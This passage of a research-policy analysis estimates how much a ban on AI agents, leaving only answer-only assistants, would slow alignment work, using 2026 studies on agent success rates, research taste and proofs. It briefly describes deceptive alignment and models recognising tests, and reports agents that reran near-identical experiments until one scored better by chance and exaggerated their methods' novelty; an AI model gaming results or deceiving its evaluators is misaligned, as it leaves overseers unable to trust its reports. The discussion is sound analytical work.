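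Under the ban, the assumed rounds take 3.5 times as much of a researcher's time when the score is clear and 1.4 times as much when it isn't. The only measured ratio falls between the two. It comes from the trial in which students spent about twice as much of their own time with Copilot as with an agent.

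## Building code and research infrastructure

A round of experiments takes an hour only if the software around it already works. Most empirical alignment teams need five kinds of infrastructure.

| Infrastructure | What it does | Settled engineering | Design decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation harness | Sends test questions to a model, then collects and scores the answers | Sending questions in batches, retrying failed requests, saving transcripts | How to score refusals and unreadable answers |
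| Activation recorder | Copies a model's activations while it runs | Attaching to a layer, writing to disk | Which layers and tokens to keep |
| Data pipeline | Creates, filters and splits data | Removing duplicates, converting formats | What to filter out, how different the test data should be |
| Training environment | Gives a model tasks, tools and a reward | Keeping runs separate, restarting crashed ones | What to reward, what the model can reach |
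| Job scheduler | Assigns runs to processors | Queues, restarts, saved checkpoints | Whose experiments go first |

Design decisions often look like minor settings, such as how an evaluation harness treats answers it can't read. If a model gives 600 right answers, 300 wrong ones and 100 unreadable ones, it scores 60% if the harness counts the unreadable answers as wrong and 67% if it drops them. In a test for deception, some of the unreadable answers may be the evasions the researcher was looking for.

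Recording activations involves similar choices. Gemma 2 9B, the model in the probe experiments, has 42 layers, each of which produces 3,584 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, a million tokens take up about 7 gigabytes for one layer and 300 for all 42. A team can save most of that space by keeping only the average over each response, which is all a simple probe needs. But to find out later which word set off the detector, the team has to run the model again.

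An answer-only assistant can write nearly all of this code and point out the choices. A ban would matter more afterwards, when somebody has to install the code, work out why it fails on a particular cluster, and keep it running as other software changes.

### How OpenAI's researchers use agents

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization ran its agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had worked fewer total hours than the people. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which covers a second OpenAI report from November, gives an October average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. More than two thirds of the researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak, on average.

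*OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) points out that these figures measure running time, not productivity. An agent that spends twelve hours rerunning a broken test adds one and a half workdays to the total.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output tokens into Epoch AI's six phases of research. In January, most went into research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the total. The breakdown covers only the agents' output, and researchers may divide their own hours quite differently. Token counts are also a poor measure of importance, since a program can take thousands of tokens to write even if the decision to write it took only ten.

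Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's own coding agent. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

OpenAI describes people across the company switching from chatbots to agents as their main way of using AI. In its research department, median token use was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. Since staff could have kept using chatbots, the switch suggests that researchers would miss agents, but the token figures overstate how much, because an agent uses far more tokens than a chatbot for the same job.

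OpenAI surveyed 101 people on how much of their team they would hypothetically give up to have frontier agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. If six people with agents get as much done as ten without them, each person is about 1.7 times as productive with agents ($10/6$). This roughly estimates how much a ban would reduce a laboratory's productivity, though it would be too low if respondents imagined falling back on older agents.

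Surveys like this have a poor record. When METR (2026) reviewed a February risk report from Anthropic, it gave little weight to a staff survey on model use because of the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers to similar questions.

### How often the agents succeed

In October, OpenAI's agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%.

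Agents' success depends on the type of task at least as much as on its length. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that serves a trained model. Checking a training run often means comparing measurements with a known pattern, such as an error that should keep falling. Inference code has to be correct and fast on particular hardware, and a change that helps one part can break another. Interpretability teams face the same difficulty when they record activations from a large model at full speed, because the recorder has to work inside the inference code.

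To measure success between January and July, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcome of each task and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain, according to its September report. If agents succeeded at 23 of 50 tasks with a clear outcome, for example, and another 50 had no clear outcome, the published rate would be 46% but the true rate could be from 23% to 73%. Tasks with unclear outcomes probably need more judgment, so agents' success rates on them may be lower than the published rates.

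The task lengths are also estimates. Epoch AI notes that when METR had a language model estimate human working time from full transcripts, its estimates were within a factor of 2 to 3 of people's own. If OpenAI's estimates are off by a factor of 2, a task in the two-to-four-hour group might take anywhere from one to eight hours.

Counting only unaided successes understates how useful agents are. In the six months to July, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An agent that needs one correction in an afternoon still saves most of that time. Under the ban, a person would have to intervene every time the code needed to run.

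The rise in the success rate from 23% to 46% is harder to interpret because researchers changed what they delegated. If agents always completed 60% of routine tasks and 10% of hard ones, an increase in routine tasks from 26% to 72% of delegated tasks would double the overall success rate from 23% to 46% with no improvement in the agents. But OpenAI observed researchers delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the success rate and hide some real improvement. The 46% is therefore better evidence of what agents can finish now than of how quickly they have improved.

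### Fewer requests for help

Several OpenAI teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped its sessions to work on other improvements. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where they asked those questions instead. Staff told the company that agents excel at troubleshooting its research infrastructure.

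Some of this benefit would survive a ban. A researcher using a support channel already describes a problem and gets advice back, much as they would with an answer-only assistant. But an agent can look through the logs and settings itself, while someone consulting an assistant has to know which logs to paste, and people who need help with infrastructure often don't.

### Anthropic's code output

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Claude's share depends partly on how one counts. When Anthropic published an earlier paper on AI that builds AI, The Next Web ran the headline *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while the news site The Decoder put the share at over 90%.

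The 45-fold rise is even weaker evidence of faster research. For the second quarter, Anthropic had reported an 8-fold rise compared with 2021 to 2024, which Kwa used to estimate research output. The baselines differ, but research at Anthropic almost certainly didn't become five times faster in one quarter. METR (2026) also considers it difficult to infer research and development productivity from code production.

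Some of the extra code is verbose or supports features that nobody would have bothered to build by hand. A commenter on Kwa's analysis describes a related problem in product development, where their team can now test more ideas at lower cost but finds good ones about as often as before.

People also have to read the code. If an engineer spent 10% of their time reviewing code in 2024, reading 45 times as much at the same speed would take four and a half times their working week. Human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder. Engineers can speed it up by reviewing less carefully or by letting another AI system review the code. For an alignment team, either choice could mean missing a harness error that distorts every result the harness produces.

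Tests catch only some of these errors. The Decoder describes several projects in which scientists had agents modernize research software. People set the goals and the validation methods, and the agents wrote the code. The problems included calculations that used more computing power than necessary and a correction factor with the wrong scale. Plausible test results weren't enough to show that the code was correct, so somebody who understood the science still had to check it.

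Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* measures the work more directly. It reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. In one example, Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired and tested it, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

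Anthropic weights the tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. If the weights reflect how long the work would take people without AI, and the 26% now takes them no time, that alone would make the work as a whole 1.35 times faster ($1/0.74$). Supervision takes some time, so the real contribution is smaller, though Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

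METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at how fast Anthropic's models improved. Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models. Over 11 weeks, a small team studied performance data on released and unreleased models, along with computing use, staffing and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees.

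METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and that it tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives a speedup from AI of about 1.7.

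That number is less firm than the confidence interval suggests. The estimate of 1.9 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see one sudden jump and otherwise no change of pace, but thinks the unreleased models rule out that interpretation. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how strong the full case is.

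The comparison period is useful for estimating the effect of a ban because most researchers at AI companies then had chatbots and, towards the end, early agents. The 1.7 therefore compares today's tools with weaker AI, not with no AI. A ban would set research back less than this suggests to the extent that today's assistants are much better than those of 2024 and 2025. But it could reduce researchers' output by more than this, because when computing power is limited, a given gain in progress requires a larger gain in output.

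### What carries over to alignment teams

These figures cover whole organizations. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Alignment teams inside the companies generally use the same computing clusters and internal models as their colleagues, so the results for routine engineering probably apply to them. The low success rate on inference code matters less to them because they don't usually serve models to the public, but it does matter when they need to record activations from a very large model.

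Small groups outside the companies have less infrastructure to build because they can use open-source tools such as Bloom, but they also have fewer people to maintain it. For a group of three with no support team, an agent that fixes a broken installation may provide help the group never had before, so losing the agent could hurt them more than it would hurt a laboratory.

Much of the infrastructure work in alignment research is getting other people's code to run. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which an AI system must reproduce the results of a published paper using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. An assistant that can only answer questions could explain each error, but a researcher would have to do the reproduction.

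But small groups can't match the laboratories' scale. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. The whole weak-to-strong experiment by Wen and colleagues cost about as much as seven and a half days at that rate. Outside groups also have to use public models, while the companies have stronger ones. These limits probably matter less for infrastructure than for large searches over training methods, because one agent can repair a broken harness about as well as ten can.

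In Anthropic's study of coding sessions, Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. An experienced interpretability researcher who rarely writes cluster software may therefore get less help from an agent with infrastructure than with experiments.

### Ranges for infrastructure

The success rates suggest a simple estimate of the time agents save. Let $p$ be the chance that an agent completes a task unaided. Let $c$ be the time a person spends briefing and checking it, and $r$ the time needed to rescue a failed attempt, both as fractions of the time the task would take without AI. Then

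$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{c + (1-p)\,r}.$$

The table assumes that $c$ is 0.15. Only the success rates come from OpenAI.

| Work | Success rate | Speedup if a rescue takes half the original time | Speedup if a person starts again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking training runs | 79% | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Tasks of two to four hours | 46% | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Inference code | 25% | 1.9 | 1.1 |

The time it takes to recover from a failed attempt makes a large difference. A half-finished harness with clear notes is easy to finish, but one that seems to work and gives wrong scores may take longer to repair than to write from scratch. Checking is also harder to skip than the formula implies, because nobody knows which attempts have failed until someone checks.

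METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is the closest thing to a trial of infrastructure work. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. This was a pilot with a single, easily scored task. Because both groups had AI, this speedup is in addition to any from Opus 4.6, so early 2026 estimates of AI speedup are probably already too low for such tasks.

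Suppose half of routine infrastructure time goes into writing code and half into getting it to run. An answer-only assistant that makes the writing four times faster but doesn't help with the rest gives an overall speedup of 1.6. It would help more with a new harness than with an old cluster that has undocumented settings. It would be nearly useless for watching a training run overnight, though fixed alarms could catch the failures somebody had foreseen.

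| Work | Agents | Answer-only assistants | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled engineering | 2.5 to 5 | 1.3 to 2 | OpenAI's success rates and assumptions about checking and rescue |
| Specialized or design-heavy work | 1.1 to 2.5 | 1.1 to 1.5 | As above, with a lower success rate |
| **Infrastructure as a whole** | **1.8 to 3.8** | **1.2 to 1.8** | Assumes that 70% of the time without AI is settled engineering |

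The upper end of 5 allows for tasks shorter than two hours, which agents probably complete more often. If we compare the two low ends with each other, and the two high ends with each other, infrastructure work would take about 1.5 to 2.1 times as long under the ban. A group that mostly installs and repairs existing tools would probably be near the top of that range, because an assistant can't save much time when there is little new code to write.

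## Theory, problem definition and choice of direction

Reliable infrastructure is of little use to a team that hasn't decided what to measure. Researchers have to choose a direction and formalize the problem before they can run an experiment or prove a theorem. AI helps much less with these tasks than with deriving results once the problem is precisely defined.

In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well during training because it expects this to let it pursue other aims later. A team choosing a direction must decide whether to spend a year on this problem or on another, such as AI systems that manipulate voters. The choice depends on how likely and how near each threat is, and on who else is working on it.

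A simple attempt to formalize deceptive alignment would compare how often a model does harm when it believes nobody is watching with how often it does harm when it believes somebody is:

$$D = P(\text{harm} \mid \text{believes it is unwatched}) - P(\text{harm} \mid \text{believes it is watched}).$$

This definition isn't good enough, because a model with a planted trigger could score high without having any plan, and a model waiting for a better opportunity would score zero. Someone has to decide which of these cases matter before an experiment can help.

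Derivation starts from fixed definitions. Suppose a deceptive model recognizes any given test with probability $r$ and behaves well only when it does. If it recognizes each test independently, it passes $n$ tests with probability $r^n$, which is about 0.5% for $r = 0.9$ and $n = 50$. An answer-only assistant can work this out in seconds. But if all the tests share one giveaway, such as an odd email address, the model recognizes either all of them or none, and its chance of passing is 90% however many tests there are. The algebra is correct in both cases. Deciding which assumption fits real tests is formalization, and here it changes the chance of passing 50 tests by a factor of about 175.

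### The formalization bottleneck

Africa argues that formalization, not execution, now limits most alignment agendas. His own team reported that it hadn't found the right precise questions for three of its five agendas. One open problem is to say what it would mean for one generation of models to align the next, precisely enough to write the procedure as pseudocode. Another is to determine whether a model's "persona" is a cluster in its activations, a hidden factor behind its behaviour, or a state it tends to return to.

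An AI system can suggest twenty formalizations of a persona, but a person still has to judge which one captures the concern. In March 2026 one researcher, Africa, guessed that exchanging ideas with an AI in this way might make the work about twice as fast, and he expected no larger speedup within 18 months. He calls the quantitative evidence thin.

Even doubling the speed of this work is a lot to expect from brainstorming with AI. If AI produced candidate definitions instantly but didn't help judge them, the work would go twice as fast only if researchers had been spending half their time thinking up candidates. A good AI critic could also speed up the judging by finding counterexamples, such as the patient model above. Both kinds of help need only text, so a ban on agents would still allow them.

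Older models were poor at this. *LLMs for Alignment Research*, an essay written when Claude 3 was new, describes them as useful for programming but useless for the mathematical philosophy its author worked on. The author found this puzzling, because both activities turn ordinary language into formal specifications. One likely difference is that a faulty program often produces an error message, while a faulty definition doesn't. That is still true, although the models the essay describes are long out of date. Those models also agreed enthusiastically with whatever the author proposed, which made them poor critics.

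Agents could help more if researchers found ways to test definitions quickly. Africa thinks formalization and strategic judgment would benefit most from new ways to check claims, such as tools that rapidly turn a proposed definition into empirical predictions. An assistant could write down the predictions, but somebody would have to run the tests. Better checking tools would speed up formalization, but a ban would then hold research back more, because agents could not run those tests.

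Some people think the field can manage without much strategic judgment. Africa reports a view that developers could show a system is safe by assembling enough independent lines of evidence, each of which others could check. Anthropic similarly says that in AI development generally, ideas that change the field are years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Their view is plausible for alignment failures that already have good benchmarks, but less plausible for deceptive alignment, because a model that successfully deceived its developers would leave nothing visibly broken.

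### Choosing the next step

Anthropic also reports that models are improving at small research decisions. It found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher took a detour, showed several models only the work up to that point, and asked each for a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's actual step. It chose the model's suggestion 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

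Anthropic had picked those moments because the researcher's choice left room for improvement. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong move, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a fraction $d$ of ordinary decisions are detours, the judge would prefer the model's step at a rate of

$$0.64\,d + 0.20\,(1-d),$$

which exceeds one half only if more than 68% of decisions are detours.

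Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) give some idea of $d$ in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*. They used a language model to reconstruct 13,271 research decisions from the code histories of 599 machine-learning projects. The projects' researchers later abandoned 11.5% of these decisions and replaced another 12.1%. If all of those count as detours, the judge would prefer the model's step about 30% of the time. This calculation is rough because code histories omit ideas that people dropped before writing any code, and a replaced decision may have been sensible when it was made.

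Suggestions that are better 30% of the time are still valuable to a researcher who can tell which ones are. The models in Anthropic's test also worked from a record of the session, much as an answer-only assistant would.

Models do better when the problem is fixed and has a score. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the model under test describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent implements it and reports the results. Twenty-four human experts directed the same coding agent under the same limits on eight tasks, which included one kind of work close to alignment, defending models against adversarial prompts. Measured by the computing time needed to reach the same score, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

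That is good evidence that models can choose experiments well once somebody has formalized the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately made the tasks easy to verify, with quick feedback, and they didn't allow the experts any AI help with their choices. Under a ban, a model could still use its judgment to write the descriptions, but people would have to do the coding agent's work, so the model would get the results it learns from more slowly.

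*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari et al., 2026) comes closer to comparing an assistant's judgment with an agent's. The researchers' agent could propose far more solutions than it could run, so they added a model to predict which were most promising. Without this model, the agent's average score on a set of machine-learning tasks was 0.684. A version of the model that only reasoned about the candidates and earlier results raised the score to 0.711, and a version that also ran small pilot experiments raised it to 0.729. Reasoning alone gave 0.027 of the 0.045 improvement, or 60%. These are small differences on scored tasks, but they suggest that a ban would remove part of AI's help with judgment as well as its help with execution.

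### Judging safety proposals

A score can measure how efficiently someone pursued a problem, but not whether the problem was worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. One question was what research would help a team whose model scores well on tests of prompt injection but is still vulnerable to new attacks in real use.

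Ten researchers with between six months and four years of safety experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four scorers, who scored it alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Before discussion, their preferences matched those of researchers in the other pair 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Discussion didn't raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards, but agreement among judgments the researchers were strongly confident in rose from 59% to 68%.

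Baig and colleagues therefore kept only confident judgments made after discussion, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate human agreement at 77%. For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the team compared one outside researcher's score for each. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

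The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Nearly all the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Fable 5's margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{92}} \approx 0.10,$$

so its true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The same calculation for people, using the 85 pairs behind the human estimate, gives 68% to 86%. Treating the two results as independent, the 17-point gap could be as small as 4 points or as large as 30. The real uncertainty is probably larger still, because the 92 pairs draw on only 50 proposals and some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs.

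Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. When both proposals answered the same question, models tended to favour the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to focus on that. Removing the question improved their accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points. A researcher who asks an assistant to compare two plans might therefore get a better answer by leaving out the question the plans are meant to answer.

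High agreement would show that a model could substitute for a colleague's opinion, but not that the opinion was right. A model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points whenever it correctly disagreed with them. The filtering also removed the close decisions, where a second opinion might be most welcome. Because every proposal was empirical, the test doesn't cover the choice between theoretical approaches or between threats.

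### Comparing judgments with results

Experts' opinions of a proposal can change once somebody carries it out. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes how Si and colleagues had 43 researchers each spend around a hundred hours on one idea. AI had produced 24 of the ideas and people the other 19. In an earlier study, reviewers had rated the AI ideas as more novel. Kanke (2026) notes in *RTASTE* that this advantage disappeared after the researchers carried out the ideas.

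Kanke's own study tested models' expectations against experimental results. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing. Working alone or as a team, each model proposed five small experiments per paper, set a threshold for each result, estimated the chance of passing it, and ranked the five. Other AI systems then attempted all 415 experiments, including the lowest-ranked ones, and completed 412.

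Kanke scored the forecasts by the Brier score,

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the stated probability and $o_i$ is 1 if the result passed the threshold and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for giving every experiment the pass rate from the other papers. But a fresh copy of the same model did about as well when it had only the paper and descriptions of the five experiments. The agents' advantage over it was 0.006, and the confidence interval included zero.

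This comparison is directly relevant to a ban because the fresh copy had no tools and worked much like an answer-only assistant, while the agents had searched the literature and could read the paper's code. The tools made no measurable difference to the forecasts. However, neither the agents nor the fresh copy had seen any experimental results, so the study doesn't show how much an agent's judgment improves as results come in.

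The agents' rankings were less useful than their forecasts. In 38% of cases, their first choice was the experiment that AI auditors valued most, against 20% for a random pick. Taking the experiment an agent had written first worked about as well, and agents tended to write the obvious ones first. The auditors and reviewers judged 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new, but found that only 73 of those went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. AI systems made all of these judgments, and Kanke had no human researchers for comparison.

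In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead used later human research as the standard. They gave models the literature of four AI fields up to the end of 2025, collected over 90,000 proposals and compared them with papers from 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as often as the papers matched one another. The proposals matched on problems and motivations far more often than on concrete methods and research plans.

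These results seem to contradict the expectation that choosing a direction will be the last thing AI learns. But it is easier to name a problem that many people will work on than to tell whether they should, and none of the four fields was alignment. A proposal could also fail to match a human paper because it was ahead of its time, so Zhong and colleagues had experts review a selection without knowing who wrote each one. The AI proposals that resembled no human paper got the worst reviews, which suggests that most weren't overlooked opportunities.

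### Agents on whole research projects

When agents have to make all the decisions in a project, small errors of judgment can accumulate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers and had researchers who wrote those papers grade the results. One question was about the structure of language models' personas and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when changes in data make a model for tables unreliable. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 for six days, with $3,000 for model use and additional money for computing.

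The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Most of the collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the human authors rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

The agents began with hypotheses much like the authors', then gave up on the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The persona agent had planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours, but it settled on one after five hours and finished with nearly two thirds of its model budget unspent. Its traits looked hand-picked and one of its measures may have been circular, so it had failed to formalize a persona well enough for its many experiments to mean much.

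AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same flaws during the project, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. A person might have made better use of those reviews, and an answer-only assistant could write them equally well. But the reviewers may have been harsh on any paper, and the study had no good paper to test this on.

Two projects are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Africa co-authored the study and graded the persona paper, so the study isn't independent support for his argument about formalization. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software showed nearly all the same failures. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team says it will keep running such tests to see how quickly better training and software overcome the agents' lack of creativity and judgment.

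*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI with a more objective standard. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gains, but it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% after adjusting for time. Fable 5's method gave no real improvement.

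Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and both exaggerated how new their methods were. A person would have to check such work closely.

However, a model's failure to invent a method can reflect weak execution as well as poor judgment. Two newer models had probably seen the paper in training but still didn't match its result. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the published method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. Knowing the right idea wasn't enough, so the test only partly supports the view that execution is solved and only judgment remains.

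In both studies, agents had to replace researchers, but a ban would take agents away from researchers who supply the judgment themselves. Those researchers would lose the agents' engineering work, which was the part the agents did best in Kirgis and colleagues' study.

### Proofs

AI is also excellent at some theoretical work, and AI systems now solve major open problems in mathematics. In March 2026, Africa expected AI to automate well-defined theoretical work 6 to 12 months later than empirical machine learning. At the time, the best model solved 37.5% of the hardest problems on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, up from about 10% a few months earlier. His forecast now looks too cautious.

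Most famous open problems in mathematics are stated precisely, often long before anyone finds a proof. When AI solves one, this is strong evidence that it can derive results but only weak evidence that it can turn a vague question into a precise one. An alignment theorist who wants to know when a hidden backdoor is detectable must first define "backdoor" and specify what the person looking for it can observe. The problem that remains may be easier than ones AI has already solved.

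An answer-only assistant can write out a proof, but whether it could have found the proof depends on the method. Under a ban, it could still reason at length, but a person would have to run any program that searches through millions of cases. Either method might produce an equally short proof, so the proof's length doesn't show how much of the work required an agent.

A ban would hinder computer-checked proofs more. Writing one in a proof assistant, a program that verifies every logical step, involves the same loop of attempts and error messages as debugging code. If a ten-page proof took 400 attempts and each required five minutes of copying, a researcher would spend 33 hours relaying messages. Teams of agents now formalize very long proofs this way, and relaying messages by hand would be unworkable at that scale. An AI assistant could still write the ordinary proof, but a person would have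 to read it more carefully.

A computer-checked proof about alignment can still rest on assumptions that don't hold for real models. For example, the checker can confirm that a deceptive model passes $n$ tests with probability $r^n$ under the stated assumptions, but it can't confirm that real models recognize each test independently of the others. Producing correct theorems quickly might even make a bad formalization more persuasive.

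### Ranges for theory and direction

No study has timed alignment theorists with and without AI, so the ranges below rest mainly on assumptions. For choosing a direction, the low end is no speedup, because TASTE gives little reason to trust models' preferences among proposals. The high end allows for help with reading and criticism. For formalization, the high end for an assistant is Africa's guess of a 2x speedup. The figure for agents is slightly higher because they can try a definition on a real model.

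The speedup for proofs depends mainly on how long a person needs to understand and check the result. If that takes between a sixth and a half of the time the proof would take without AI, an AI assistant speeds up the work by a factor of 2 to 6. With agents that can run a proof assistant, the person mainly has to check that the formal statement means what it should, so the assumed checking time falls to between 10% and 40% of the time the proof would take without AI.

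| Work | Assumed share of time without AI | Agents | Answer-only assistants | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a direction | 20% | 1.0 to 1.3 | 1.0 to 1.3 | Assumption, informed by TASTE |
| Formalization | 50% | 1.2 to 2.5 | 1.2 to 2 | Africa's guess, extended by assumption |
| Proving and deriving | 30% | 2.5 to 10 | 2 to 6 | Assumptions about checking time |
| **Theory and direction as a whole** | **100%** | **1.4 to 2.6** | **1.3 to 2.2** | Amdahl's law applied to the rows above |

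Theory and choice of direction would take about 1.04 to 1.2 times as long under the ban, based on the same comparison of ranges as for infrastructure. A group that spent 80% of its time on proofs and the rest on formalization could take up to about 1.5 times as long, because its agents would do a lot of checking by computer. A group still looking for the right definition of deceptive alignment would lose very little time, unless it had found a way to test its definitions on real models.

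## Writing up and checking results

A proof or an experiment is of little use to other researchers until somebody has written it up and checked it. This stage includes five kinds of work, and agents matter much more for some than for others.

| Work | What an answer-only assistant can do | What needs an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the literature | Summarize and compare papers that a person supplies | Follow references through dozens of papers unattended |
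| Drafting | Nearly all of it | Update the text whenever the results change |
| Making figures | Write the plotting code | Run the code, look at the figure and fix it |
| Deciding what the results show | Suggest other explanations, criticize claims | Run a further test to choose between explanations |
| Checking | Find faulty arguments, bad arithmetic and missing controls | Rerun the analysis, trace a number to its source |

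The ban's effect on literature searches depends largely on whether it counts a search as an action. An assistant with no search tool may cite papers that don't exist, so the researcher has to find the papers and paste them in. A ban could allow searches through fixed, human-written code, as LawZero's design does.

Agents are harder to replace for tracing numbers to their source. Suppose a draft gives a detector's success rate as 82%, and a co-author suspects that the figure comes from an old run. An agent can search the result files, find the run and recalculate the rate, while an assistant can only suggest which files to open. But a script that copies every number from the results into the paper could prevent many such errors, and an assistant could write it.

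### How much time it takes

In about 2022, before AI could do much of this work, ten AI safety researchers described their jobs in interviews. One spent about a month choosing an idea, one to six months implementing it, and about a month on the final experiments and the paper. That last phase took between an eighth and a third of the project. Another researcher spent about six hours coding and one hour reading on empirical days, and split theory days fairly evenly between reading, writing and thinking.

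Writing and checking, including the reading but not the final experiments, probably take between a fifth and a third of an empirical project, and more of a theoretical one. This is a guess based on a few people's accounts. It helps that the interviews are old, though, because the slowdown formula uses shares of time without AI.

Recent studies measure what scientists use AI for, which isn't the same as how they spend their time. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions. Data analysis made up 33.7% of the sessions with Claude and 48.1% of those with the agent Claude Code, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research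 Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Scientists seem to prefer agents for data analysis, so a ban would probably disrupt that more than their writing.

In a survey of more than 600 scientists, respondents reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026, *AI in Science*). For someone who works 40 hours a week, that means doing about 47 hours' worth of work, or working about 1.2 times as fast. But 46% of the scientists who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking AI's output, according to the same survey, as cited in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026).

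### More drafts than people can read

Gusev and Bernal Neira had a more extreme version of this problem. They gave groups of coding agents a research area and access to papers and computing tools, and told them to keep making progress, but gave them no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents wrote 22 complete drafts, mostly in optimization theory, and had material for 23 more papers. The subscriptions cost $800 a month.

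Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that writing a paper took more tokens than getting its results, partly because they had five fresh AI reviewers check each stage. They found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, but expect a full review to take months. The output is 1,699 pages long, so one person reading ten pages a day would need 170 working days.

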